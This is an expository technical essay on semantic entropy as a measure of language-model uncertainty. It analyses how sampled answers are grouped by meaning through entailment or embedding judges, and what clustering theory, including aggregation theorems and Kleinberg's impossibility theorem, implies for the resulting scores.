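# What clustering theory implies about measuring language model uncertainty by grouping answers by meaning

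## How sampled answers are grouped by meaning and turned into an uncertainty score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It may therefore answer the same question differently each time. Researchers use the spread of these answers to estimate how uncertain the model is, because an answer that changes from sample to sample is often wrong. For semantic entropy, a widely used measure of this kind, a program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the answers' distribution over the groups.

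Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) and applied it to what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes names a neighbouring one.

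The middle step, grouping, is a clustering problem, which means dividing items into groups by similarity. Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied what clustering procedures can and cannot do. Their results are relevant to semantic entropy because its score depends on the groups, though researchers disagree about whether the method is only clustering.

### Why entropy over word sequences runs too high

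Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Entropy computed over distinct strings of words can overstate a language model's uncertainty, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Kuhn and colleagues give a toy example in which a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the three strings were "Paris", "Rome" and "London".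 But the first two strings give the same answer, and adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

By a standard identity, entropy over strings equals entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning, so the gap is the wording term. In the example, the probabilities of the two Paris wordings are in the ratio 5 to 4, which gives an entropy of 0.687 nats. Paris has probability 0.9, so the wording term is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618 nats, and adding the 0.325 nats for meanings gives the 0.943 nats for strings. Because the wording term is never negative, string entropy never understates uncertainty about meaning, and it overstates it most when there are many ways to phrase one answer. Discarding the wording term seems to lose little information about correctness. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where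 Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured it separately and found it only weakly correlated with whether the answer was right.

### From samples to groups

Both the 2023 and the 2024 versions sample ten answers per question in their main experiments. The score depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. One setting, temperature, flattens or sharpens the distribution over next tokens. A low temperature gives near-identical answers, while a high one gives varied but less accurate ones. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded unlikely tokens. They also drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best reply, and the score should predict whether that answer is correct.

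The next step is to test whether answers mean the same thing. Both papers say that two answers mean the same if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. "The service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service was launched in 1998", but the second does not entail the first, so the two answers count as different in meaning. The test must also include the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

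The grouping rule is greedy: it handles the answers one at a time and never revisits a decision.

1. The first answer opens the first group.
2. The program compares each later answer with one representative of each existing group, namely the group's first member.
3. If entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that group.
4. If the test fails for every existing group, the answer opens a new one.

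Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Six say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but if the groups form in that order, the greedy rule needs only 12 comparisons, each testing entailment in both directions. Comparing an answer with only one representative of a group is valid if having the same meaning is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Real entailment tests make errors and are not strictly transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge.

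### From groups to a score

Write C₁ to C_k for the groups the program has found. The score is

SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ),

and there are two ways to fill in P(Cᵢ), the probability of a group. The discrete formula counts answers. If nᵢ of the M sampled answers fall in group i, then

P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ / M.

The weighted formula adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in the group, and divides by the total over all groups:

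P(Cᵢ) = (sum of p(s) over the answers s in Cᵢ) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers).

The table shows both calculations for the ten replies about Australia, using invented sequence probabilities of 0.5 for each Canberra answer, 0.3 for each Sydney answer and 0.2 for the Melbourne answer.

| Group | Answers | Share by counting | Sum of sequence probabilities | Share by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
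| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Counting gives contributions of 0.3065, 0.3612 and 0.2303 for the three groups, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.898 nats, about the entropy of two and a half equally likely meanings. The score would be zero if all ten answers shared one meaning, and ln 10, or 2.303 nats, if each meant something different. These ten answers would also score 2.303 nats if the program counted every wording as a separate outcome. Weighting gives a lower score, 0.709 nats, because the invented probabilities favour the largest group.

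The Canberra "probability" can be 3.0 because Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised values, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. True probabilities of distinct strings could never add up to more than one, but these values can, which is why the weighted formula needs its division. Farquhar and colleagues normalise because the product shrinks with every added token, so long answers would look improbable merely for being long. They concede that the practice has "little theoretical justification" in the literature. Length normalisation also makes the two formulas estimate slightly different quantities. With plain sequence probabilities, and each distinct string counted once, both would approach the same entropy as the number of samples grew. This isn't guaranteed with length-normalised weights, because they are not the probabilities with which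 the model produces its answers.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well. Counting needs only the text of the answers, so they used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. But a meaning absent from the sample adds nothing to the score, so with ten answers the score tends to be too low.

The 2023 paper used a different estimate, the plain average of −ln p(Cᵢ) over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased. That would be right if the average ran over the sampled answers, so that common meanings counted more often than rare ones, but the printed formula counts every group once. With true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate settles at 1.339 nats once all three meanings have been sampled, which is more than ln 3 (1.099 nats), the largest entropy that three groups can have. The 2024 formula corrects this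 by weighting each group by its probability, so scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

### Three kinds of equivalence judge

Everything so far assumes a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The model that does this is called the equivalence judge, and three kinds are in use.

**Entailment classifiers** were the original choice. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, that was trained on sentence pairs labeled for entailment. They joined the question to each of the two answers and fed both texts to the classifier, which outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". They then repeated the test with the order reversed. Each comparison takes much less computation than generating another answer.

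**Prompted language models** can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its output agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of errors. They gave it the question and both answers and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. For a separate test on biographies, they returned to DeBERTa and loosened the rule, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule groups "1998" with "1 October 1998". How finely answers are grouped therefore depends on both the model that tests entailment and the rule for combining the two directions.

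**Embeddings with a threshold** can also determine whether two answers count as equivalent. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Two answers count as equivalent when the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a chosen value. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, needed a method that worked in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, with a threshold of 0.75 that they chose after native speakers had evaluated the results. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so each pair of answers needs only one comparison. But high similarity does not guarantee that the answers entail each other, because answers that differ in one decisive word can still have similar vectors.

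The method remains in regular use. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, treat semantic clustering as one of four families of technique, alongside asking a model to state its confidence, reading its internal probabilities, and measuring how similar its answers are. Liang and colleagues ran semantic entropy in experiments in 2026, with 20 samples per question. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, included it in a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Their implementation draws five samples and uses RoBERTa, another entailment classifier, because the usual DeBERTa model would not run on their system. It weights answers by likelihood. Where likelihoods are missing, it weights answers equally, which turns the weighted formula into the counting one. Semantic entropy serves as a standard point of comparison in that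 benchmark and often trails simpler detectors.

These papers all report semantic entropy, but they compute it with different judges, sample sizes and weights. A value such as 0.898 means little unless the reader knows which ones a paper used.

### The same procedure in the language of clustering

In clustering theory, grouping usually starts from a distance between each pair of items, a number that is the same in either order and larger the more the items differ. An embedding gives a graded distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity, while a yes-or-no judge gives a crude one with only two possible values for pairs of different answers.

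The output is a grouping, or partition, in which each answer belongs to exactly one group. For ten answers, the grouping rule picks one of 115,975 possible groupings. One grouping refines another if it can be made by splitting some of the other's groups. For example, if a stricter judge split the six Canberra answers into four and two, the resulting groups of 4, 2, 3 and 1 would refine the original 6, 3 and 1. Entropy over strings uses the extreme case in which each distinct string forms its own group.

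There are two ways to validate a grouping or the score that comes from it. Internal validation uses only the data that went into the result, for example to check that answers within a group are closer to one another than to answers outside it. External validation compares the result with independently obtained labels. Kuhn and colleagues did this by labelling 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets, to see whether the entailment classifier recognised answers with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues did it by comparing their uncertainty scores with the datasets' reference answers.

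One of these two external checks tests whether the groups match the answers' meanings. The other tests whether the model tends to be wrong where semantic entropy is high.

A good answer to either question does not settle the other. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The program put these in two groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the model was right and its replies did not conflict. One could defend the split on logical grounds, since a full date is more specific than a year, but the distinction probably did not matter for that question. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agree but are wrong. Regrouping them by meaning would not help, because they do share a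 meaning. This is a confident error, a kind of systematic mistake that Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect. The formula does not account for which group is right, so if six of the ten answers about Australia had named Sydney and three Canberra, the score would still be 0.898 nats.

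## When pairwise judgements of sameness define groups, and when they do not

An equivalence judge compares answers two at a time, but semantic entropy is calculated from groups of answers. Some sets of pairwise judgements determine the groups completely. When no grouping fits all the judgements, the score depends on how the grouping rule handles the conflict.

### The condition for a unique grouping

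Say that two answers match if the judge's verdict on them is "same". The verdicts fit a grouping if answers in the same group always match and answers in different groups never do. Such a grouping exists exactly when matching has three properties, and there is then only one:

- **Reflexivity:** every answer matches itself.
- **Symmetry:** if A matches B, then B matches A.
- **Transitivity:** if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

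Being in the same group has all three properties, so verdicts that lack one of them cannot fit any grouping. Conversely, if matching has all three, each answer has a set of answers that match it, and these sets form a grouping. By reflexivity, every answer belongs to its own set. If the sets of A and B share an answer X, then A matches X and X matches B, so A matches B. Whatever matches one then also matches the other, so the two sets are identical. Two different sets therefore never overlap. No other grouping fits, because an answer's group must contain exactly the answers that match it. A relation with these three properties is called an equivalence relation.

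Two-way entailment, judged without error, has all three properties. It is transitive because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and the same holds in reverse. With a real judge, testing both directions ensures symmetry, and a program can ensure reflexivity by treating identical texts as matching, but nothing ensures transitivity, because the judge handles each pair separately. In an appendix, Kuhn and colleagues describe their entailment test as slightly "soft", since it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. They acknowledge that there may then be no unique set of groups, but they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs, and they leave a better grouping rule to future work.

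Comparing embeddings against a threshold can give intransitive matches without any mistake. With a cosine threshold of 0.75, two answers match if their vectors are less than about 41 degrees apart. If three vectors lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.87 and matches, but the outer pair has a cosine of 0.5 and does not.

There is some evidence that conflicts are rare when answers are short. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they occurred under the greedy rule on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with five brief answers per question by default. Pairs that shared a group without matching averaged 0.006 per question for one model and 0.012 for another. Matching pairs in different groups averaged 0.024 and 0.028. These rates may not hold for more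 answers or longer ones. Five answers contain only 10 triples in which transitivity could fail, while ten contain 120 and twenty contain 1,140. Longer answers can also partly agree in more ways.

### The smallest failure

Suppose a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower was finished and gives three answers: "1887" (A), "the late 1880s" (B) and "1889" (C). The judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Under the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, even a perfect judge would give these verdicts, because each year entails "the late 1880s" but the two years contradict each other.

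No grouping fits all the verdicts, but the greedy rule always produces one. If B comes first, it represents the first group, both other answers match it, and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins A, and C ends up alone because it does not match A. Two groups with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 have an entropy of 0.637 nats. If C comes first, B joins C, A ends up alone, and the entropy is again 0.637. Of the six orders, two give 0 and four give 0.637, although the answers and the verdicts never change.

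The gap can be much larger with ten answers. Suppose one answer is "the 1880s" and the other nine name nine different years in that decade. The vague answer matches every year, but no two years match. If the vague answer comes first, all ten answers form one group and the score is 0. If any other answer comes first, the vague answer joins that year and the other eight years stand alone, for a score of 2.164 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303. A case this extreme is unlikely.

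### Repairs and their assumptions

Each rule below removes the conflict by overriding some verdicts in favour of others. The table gives the scores these rules produce for the three Eiffel Tower answers.

| Grouping rule | Entropy in nats | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the first member | 0 in two orders, 0.637 in four | Any member can represent its group |
| Merge everything linked by a chain | 0 | Every match is right |
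| Require a match with every member | 0.637 | Every non-match is right |
| Average the greedy score over all orders | 0.424 | The order is only noise |
| Use the average match with a group's members | 0 in four orders, 0.637 in two | Strong matches can make up for weak ones |
| Contradict the fewest verdicts | 0 or 0.637 (a tie) | Both kinds of error are equally likely |

**Merging chains** means putting two answers in the same group whenever a series of matches connects them. The result does not depend on the order in which answers are compared. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a prompted language model as the judge, and adopts this rule because such a judge may be intransitive. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) applies the rule to answers about medical images, with a filter that keeps contradictory answers apart. A safeguard like this seems necessary, because one false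 match can merge two large groups, and meaning can shift gradually along a chain. With the 0.75 threshold, seven vectors spaced 30 degrees apart would form one group even though the first points in the opposite direction from the last. For embeddings, *HEDGE* sets the threshold at the value that best separates wrong answers from right ones. That may make the score better at detecting wrong answers, but it does not ensure that the groups match meanings.

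*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the diversity of claims that language models make, uses a half-way version. A claim joins a group if it matches at least one member, and a second clustering step then breaks up the larger groups. The first step still depends on the order in which claims are processed. If "1887" and "1889" are already in separate groups, "the late 1880s" matches both but joins only one, so the groups stay separate.

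**Requiring a match with every member**, the opposite policy, prevents drift, but one missed match is enough to split a meaning. For the Eiffel Tower answers, this rule gives 0.637 nats in every order, but the order still decides which groups form because the vague answer can join either year. The choice between the two rules can matter more than the order. For the ten answers about the 1880s, chain merging gives 0 nats in every order and the every-member rule gives 2.164.

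**Comparing with one representative**, as the greedy rule does, requires fewer comparisons, but the choice of representative depends on the order in which answers arrive. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) processes answers from most to least probable, so that the most probable wording represents each group. This makes the result reproducible, but if the most probable answer is also the vaguest, its group can still include answers that contradict each other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead builds each group around a central member and rejects any grouping that contains a loose group. A central member is a better representative than an arbitrary one, but the method still requires a choice of how loose a group can be.

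**Averaging over orders** takes little extra compute once the judge has compared all 45 pairs of ten answers, because every order can reuse the same verdicts. Independent samples already arrive in random order, so a single greedy run has the same expected score as the average. Averaging therefore reduces noise but not bias. The average also may not equal the entropy of any actual grouping. For example, no grouping of the three Eiffel Tower answers has an entropy of 0.424 nats.

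**The Chinese-restaurant-process variant** is named after a probability model in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) scores each pair of answers by the stronger of the two entailment directions, then averages a new answer's scores against all members of each group. The answer joins the group with the highest average unless the score for a new group, α/(α + k), is higher. Here k is the number of groups so far and α is a setting, 0.5 in the paper's experiments.

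Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one judgement, but the result still depends on the order of the answers. The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of groups grows. To join a group, an answer needs an average above 0.33 when there is one group, 0.2 when there are two and 0.14 when there are three. An answer with a new meaning is therefore more likely to be put in the wrong group if it comes late.

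Kaur and colleagues report better results than ordinary semantic entropy in nearly all their comparisons, usually by less than one point. They scored methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is high when discarding the most uncertain answers leaves mostly correct ones. With GPT-4 as the grader and length-normalised scores, the average over two models rose from 84.56 to 85.21 on conversational questions and from 84.67 to 85.29 on trivia. They changed both the test for a match and the grouping rule, so we can't tell from these gains whether the grouping rule helped.

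**Correlation clustering** looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts. It minimises

cost = (matching pairs in different groups) + (non-matching pairs in the same group).

If every pairwise judgement has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the grouping that contradicts the fewest judgements is also the one that makes the observed judgements most probable. Independence is doubtful, though, because one vague answer can make many judgements questionable.

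Finding the grouping that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm is even guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the minimum, though some are guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of it. A simple one picks an answer at random, groups it with all remaining answers that match it, and repeats with the rest. On average, it contradicts at most three times the minimum number of judgements, and more elaborate methods based on linear programming bring the factor below 1.5. For ten answers, a program can find the best grouping by checking all 115,975 possibilities.

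If answers arrive in random order and each joins the earliest representative it matches, the greedy rule forms exactly the same groups as the random-pick algorithm. It therefore has the same guarantee, which justifies the rule better than inspecting its outputs does.

However, the guarantee applies to the number of contradicted verdicts, not to the entropy. Grouping all three Eiffel Tower answers together contradicts one verdict and gives an entropy of 0. Putting either year alone also contradicts one verdict, but gives 0.637 nats. No grouping contradicts fewer. For the ten answers about the 1880s, the minimum is eight contradicted verdicts, which can be reached by grouping the vague answer with one year (2.164 nats) or with two (1.973 nats). Weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence would break most such ties, provided that the confidence reflects how reliable the verdict is.

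One could also group answers without pairwise judgements. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a language model all the answers in one prompt and asks for a list of group numbers. Such a list always describes a valid grouping, so intransitivity cannot appear. But the model still has to resolve the underlying conflict by a rule that nobody can examine, and its choice may depend on the order of the answers in the prompt.

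### Several judges

A panel of judges might seem a natural remedy for unreliable verdicts. But majority voting can create intransitivity even when every judge is transitive. Suppose three judges group three answers as follows:

- Judge 1: {A, B} and {C}
- Judge 2: {A} and {B, C}
- Judge 3: {A, B, C}

Judges 1 and 3 match A with B, and judges 2 and 3 match B with C, but only judge 3 matches A with C. The majority therefore matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

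The problem goes well beyond majority voting. Research on combining equivalence relations goes back to Mirkin in 1975, and Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, proved the central theorem. Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010), in *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, spell out its conditions. There are at least three items, every judge supplies a valid grouping, and the panel must return a valid grouping whatever the judges supply. The panel's rule must also satisfy three requirements:

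- If every judge puts two items together, so does the panel.
- If every judge separates two items, so does the panel.
- The panel's verdict on two items depends only on the judges' verdicts on those two items. This requirement is called binary independence.

By the theorem, a rule qualifies only if there is a fixed, non-empty set of judges such that the panel puts two items together exactly when every judge in that set does. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, call this an oligarchy, because each member can veto a merger but cannot force one unless it is the only member, in which case it decides everything.

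The central step of the proof explains why majority rule fails. Call a set of judges sufficient if the panel merges two items whenever exactly those judges match them. Take two sufficient sets, S and T, and suppose that exactly the judges in S match A with B, exactly those in T match B with C, and exactly those in both match A with C. The panel merges A with B and B with C, so it must also merge A with C, which makes the overlap of S and T sufficient too. Repeating the argument leads to one smallest sufficient set, whose members hold the vetoes. Under majority rule, judges 1 and 3 are sufficient and so are judges 2 and 3, but their overlap is judge 3 alone, who is not a majority.

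Relaxing the conditions a little does not help much. In *Classification aggregation*, Filmus (2026) identified the pair-by-pair rules that remain without the two unanimity requirements. Such a rule may keep certain items apart regardless of the votes, but within any block of three or more items that it can merge, it is again an oligarchy or merges everything. Filmus also allowed occasional intransitive results, assuming that judges choose groupings independently from a distribution that gives every grouping some chance and treats all items alike. Under these assumptions, a pair-by-pair rule that produces valid groupings often enough, and does not almost always separate some pair, must nearly coincide with an oligarchy. The required frequency does not depend on the number of judges, so adding judges does not avoid this result.

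Real judges are not independent in this way, because they mostly agree on clear cases. With three judges and three answers, the majority's judgements are intransitive only if one judge groups all three answers together and the other two each match a different pair. If each judge chose at random among the five possible groupings, this would happen 14.4% of the time. Reasonably good judges should produce it much less often. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but majority voting may still work well in practice.

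A panel has four options left. One is to accept vetoes, as Manchingal and colleagues do. Their judges are five versions of one language model, fine-tuned in different ways, and two answers count as surely equivalent only if all five agree. Adding a judge can split groups but never merge them, so the entropy tends to rise with the size of the panel for reasons unrelated to the answering model's uncertainty. Unanimity also does not guarantee a valid grouping here, because the theorem assumes that each judge's judgements are transitive, and these judges decide pair by pair, so theirs may not be. The method therefore still needs a representative for each group.

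The panel can also drop the requirement to separate what every judge separates, and merge all answers linked by a chain of matches, even if the matches come from different judges. Dimitrov and colleagues analyse this family of rules as a near mirror image of the veto rules. Manchingal and colleagues compute such a grouping to check how unsettled meaning is for their panel. For the three judges above, the veto rule gives three groups and 1.099 nats, while chain merging gives one group and 0 nats. Reporting both values would show how much of the score depends on the panel's choice of rule.

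If the panel gives up binary independence, it can compare whole groupings and, for example, choose the one with the fewest total disagreements with the judges. This is correlation clustering with the judges' votes as weights. Endriss and Grandi note that such distance-based rules are typically intractable, though ten answers pose no difficulty. This rule does not settle the example, because the three judges' own groupings tie.

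It may be simplest to compute the entropy under each judge and average the results, without forming a panel grouping. Here the average is 0.424 nats. The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, and the separate entropies show how much the judges differ.

### Meanings that overlap

In the cases so far, the answers had a true grouping, which the judge could get right or wrong. Answers that differ in detail, such as "1889" and "the late 1880s", may not have one. As with the BSkyB launch dates, strict two-way entailment separates them even when the difference does not matter to the person asking.

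Kaur and colleagues use a different example to argue against requiring entailment in both directions. One reply to a question about the capital of France is "Paris", and another adds that the city is romantic and more than 2,000 years old. Only the longer reply entails the shorter one, but both give the same answer to the question. Kaur and colleagues therefore treat two replies as equivalent if either entails the other. This works for the Paris example because the extra detail is irrelevant to the question, but a rule based only on the direction of entailment can't distinguish that case from the Eiffel Tower example, where the extra detail is the answer.

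Medical answers raise the same difficulty. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, instructs a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, NSAIDs, so the first instruction groups them and the second separates them. If four answers say ibuprofen, three say naproxen and three say "an NSAID", the entropy is 0 when answers are grouped by class and 1.089 nats when the three kinds of answer are kept separate. *Calibrated?* acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That seems right for a single question, but people use the score to compare questions, and a comparison means little if one question's answers are grouped by drug and another's by class.

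Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep overlapping answers in separate groups but record which group entails which. Their example is "queen elizabeth", which could mean Elizabeth II or another Elizabeth. They assign the vague answer's probability to the set of meanings it covers, then divide it equally among those meanings. Ignoring answers that the sample missed, suppose that six answers say "1889" and four say "the late 1880s". Half of the vague answers' 0.4 goes to 1889 and half to the other late-1880s years, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.500 nats. Separate groups without this division would give 0.673 nats, and a merged group would give 0.

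This sensibly treats vagueness as partial agreement, but the equal division is a convention and is not derived from the model's answers. The method detected errors better than ordinary semantic entropy in most of 40 comparisons. However, it also allows for unseen answers, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of the overlaps.

A tolerance does not remove the problem. If years count as the same when they are at most two apart, 1887 matches 1889 and 1889 matches 1891, but 1887 does not match 1891. Grouping by decade is transitive, but it separates 1889 from 1890 while joining 1880 to 1889. However good the judge is, any grouping of a scale that runs in small steps must either separate two neighbours or put the whole scale in one group. Someone has to decide how much detail the question calls for, preferably before seeing the scores, or else use a graded measure. *Semantic Uncertainty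 Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that a graded measure can treat answers as related without treating them as equivalent.

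## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem applied to groups of answers

An embedding model gives a distance for every pair of answers, and a grouping rule uses these distances to group the answers. Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that every such rule lacks at least one of three properties that each seem reasonable. The theorem matters for semantic entropy mainly because it follows from a stronger result that limits the scores a rule can produce.

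### Three properties that no rule combines

Take n sampled answers. A distance function d gives each pair of different answers a positive distance d(i, j). A grouping rule f takes a distance function and returns a grouping f(d). The three properties are:

- **Scale invariance:** f(αd) = f(d) for every d and every number α > 0. The unit of distance makes no difference.
- **Richness:** for every grouping Γ of the n answers, there is some d with f(d) = Γ.
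- **Consistency:** suppose f(d) = Γ. If d′ leaves pairs within each group of Γ as close as before or closer, and pairs in different groups as far apart as before or farther, then f(d′) = Γ.

The theorem holds for any set of two or more answers. With only two answers, scale invariance and richness conflict even without consistency. There is a single distance, and every positive number is a positive multiple of every other, so a scale-invariant rule must either always join the two answers or always separate them, while richness requires both groupings to be possible. With three or more answers, a rule can have any two of the properties but not all three.

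### The proof

A set of groupings is an antichain if no grouping in it refines another. Kleinberg showed that if a rule has scale invariance and consistency, its possible outputs form an antichain. The impossibility theorem follows because splitting any group produces a refinement, so the set of all groupings is not an antichain.

The proof first uses consistency. Suppose f(d) = Γ for some d. Let a be no larger than the smallest distance within a group of Γ, and b no smaller than the largest distance between groups, with a < b. Take any distance function that puts pairs within groups of Γ at most a apart and all other pairs at least b apart. Its distances within groups are no larger than those in d, and its distances between groups are no smaller, so f again returns Γ. The pair (a, b) is then said to force Γ.

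Scale invariance then produces the contradiction. Suppose the rule can output both a grouping Γ₁ and a refinement of it, Γ₀. Let (a₁, b₁) force Γ₁ and (a₀, b₀) force Γ₀. Build a distance function with three levels:

- ε for pairs that share a group in Γ₀, where ε is less than a₀a₁/b₀
- a₁ for pairs that Γ₁ joins but Γ₀ separates
- b₁ for pairs that Γ₁ separates

Pairs in the same group of Γ₁ are at most a₁ apart and all other pairs are b₁ apart, so the output is Γ₁. Now multiply every distance by b₀/a₁. The lowest level becomes less than a₀, the middle level becomes exactly b₀, and the top level becomes greater than b₀. With these distances the output must be Γ₀, but scale invariance requires it to still be Γ₁.

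Suppose a model gives four replies about the Eiffel Tower, two of them wordings of "1887" and two of them wordings of "1889". A rule joins all four whenever no two are more than 0.2 apart, and it separates the years whenever wordings of the same year are at most 0.1 apart and wordings of different years are at least 0.5 apart. If the distances are 0.02 within a year and 0.2 between years, the rule forms one group and the entropy is 0. Multiplying every distance by 2.5 changes only the unit, but the distances become 0.05 and 0.5, so the rule forms two groups and the entropy is 0.693 nats.

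### What the antichain result does to the score

Entropy is zero exactly when all answers fall in one group. Every other grouping refines that one, so an antichain that contains it can contain no other grouping. Therefore, if a scale-invariant and consistent rule ever produces zero entropy, it always does.

The same thing happens at the other end of the scale. The grouping in which every answer stands alone refines all others, so a rule with both properties that can ever report the maximum, ln n, must always report it. A rule with both properties that distinguishes between samples at all therefore cannot reach either end. With ten answers and probabilities from counting, its scores must lie between 0.325 nats, for nine matching answers and one that stands alone, and 2.164 nats, for one matching pair and eight answers that stand alone. It cannot report full agreement among samples, which is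 when users most want to trust the model.

Semantic entropy runs into the problem even if a rule has very little richness. The rule only has to be able to return one meaning in some cases and more than one in others. Full richness is arguably too much to ask, since few applications need every possible grouping. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, criticise it on other grounds, arguing that a rule that can fit any grouping to any data has trouble learning a structure that carries over to new data.

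Kleinberg also proved the converse, that for every antichain there is a rule with scale invariance and consistency whose outputs are exactly the groupings in it. The rule picks the grouping in the antichain with the smallest total distance within groups. So the two properties together require only that the set of possible outputs be an antichain.

### Three places to stop merging

Kleinberg used single linkage to show that any two of his properties are compatible. Single linkage links the closest pair of answers first, then the next closest, and so on. Answers connected by a chain of links form a group. Without a stopping rule, all the answers end up in one group, so the result depends on the rule chosen.

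**A fixed distance threshold** links only pairs that are at most r apart. This is chain merging with a numerical cut-off. It has richness, because any grouping can be produced by setting distances below r within groups and above r between them. It has consistency, because shrinking a distance cannot break a link and stretching one cannot create a link. But it lacks scale invariance, because doubling every distance can push linked pairs past r.

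Most embedding-based versions of semantic entropy use a fixed threshold. Datta and colleagues chose a cosine threshold of 0.75, which is a distance of 0.25 if distance means one minus the cosine. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests DBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions, with a radius of 0.075. If one answer is enough to start a group, DBSCAN is the same as single linkage with a fixed threshold. Gautam and colleagues tune their threshold automatically, but after tuning it is also a fixed distance.

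Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, use average linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, and they stop at a fixed value. They call cosine similarity "scale-invariant" in the sense that it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Kleinberg's condition instead requires the groups to stay the same when all the distances are multiplied by the same positive number. Their method doesn't meet this condition, because multiplying the distances without changing the stopping value can change the groups.

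With **a fixed number of groups**, single linkage stops when k groups remain. This rule satisfies scale invariance because multiplying all distances by the same number does not change their order. It also satisfies consistency, but it fails richness because it can only produce groupings with k groups. With ten answers and k = 3, the score must lie between 0.639 and 1.089 nats. The ten answers about Australia's capital happen to name three cities, so k = 3 fits them, but ten answers that all said Canberra would still be split into three groups.

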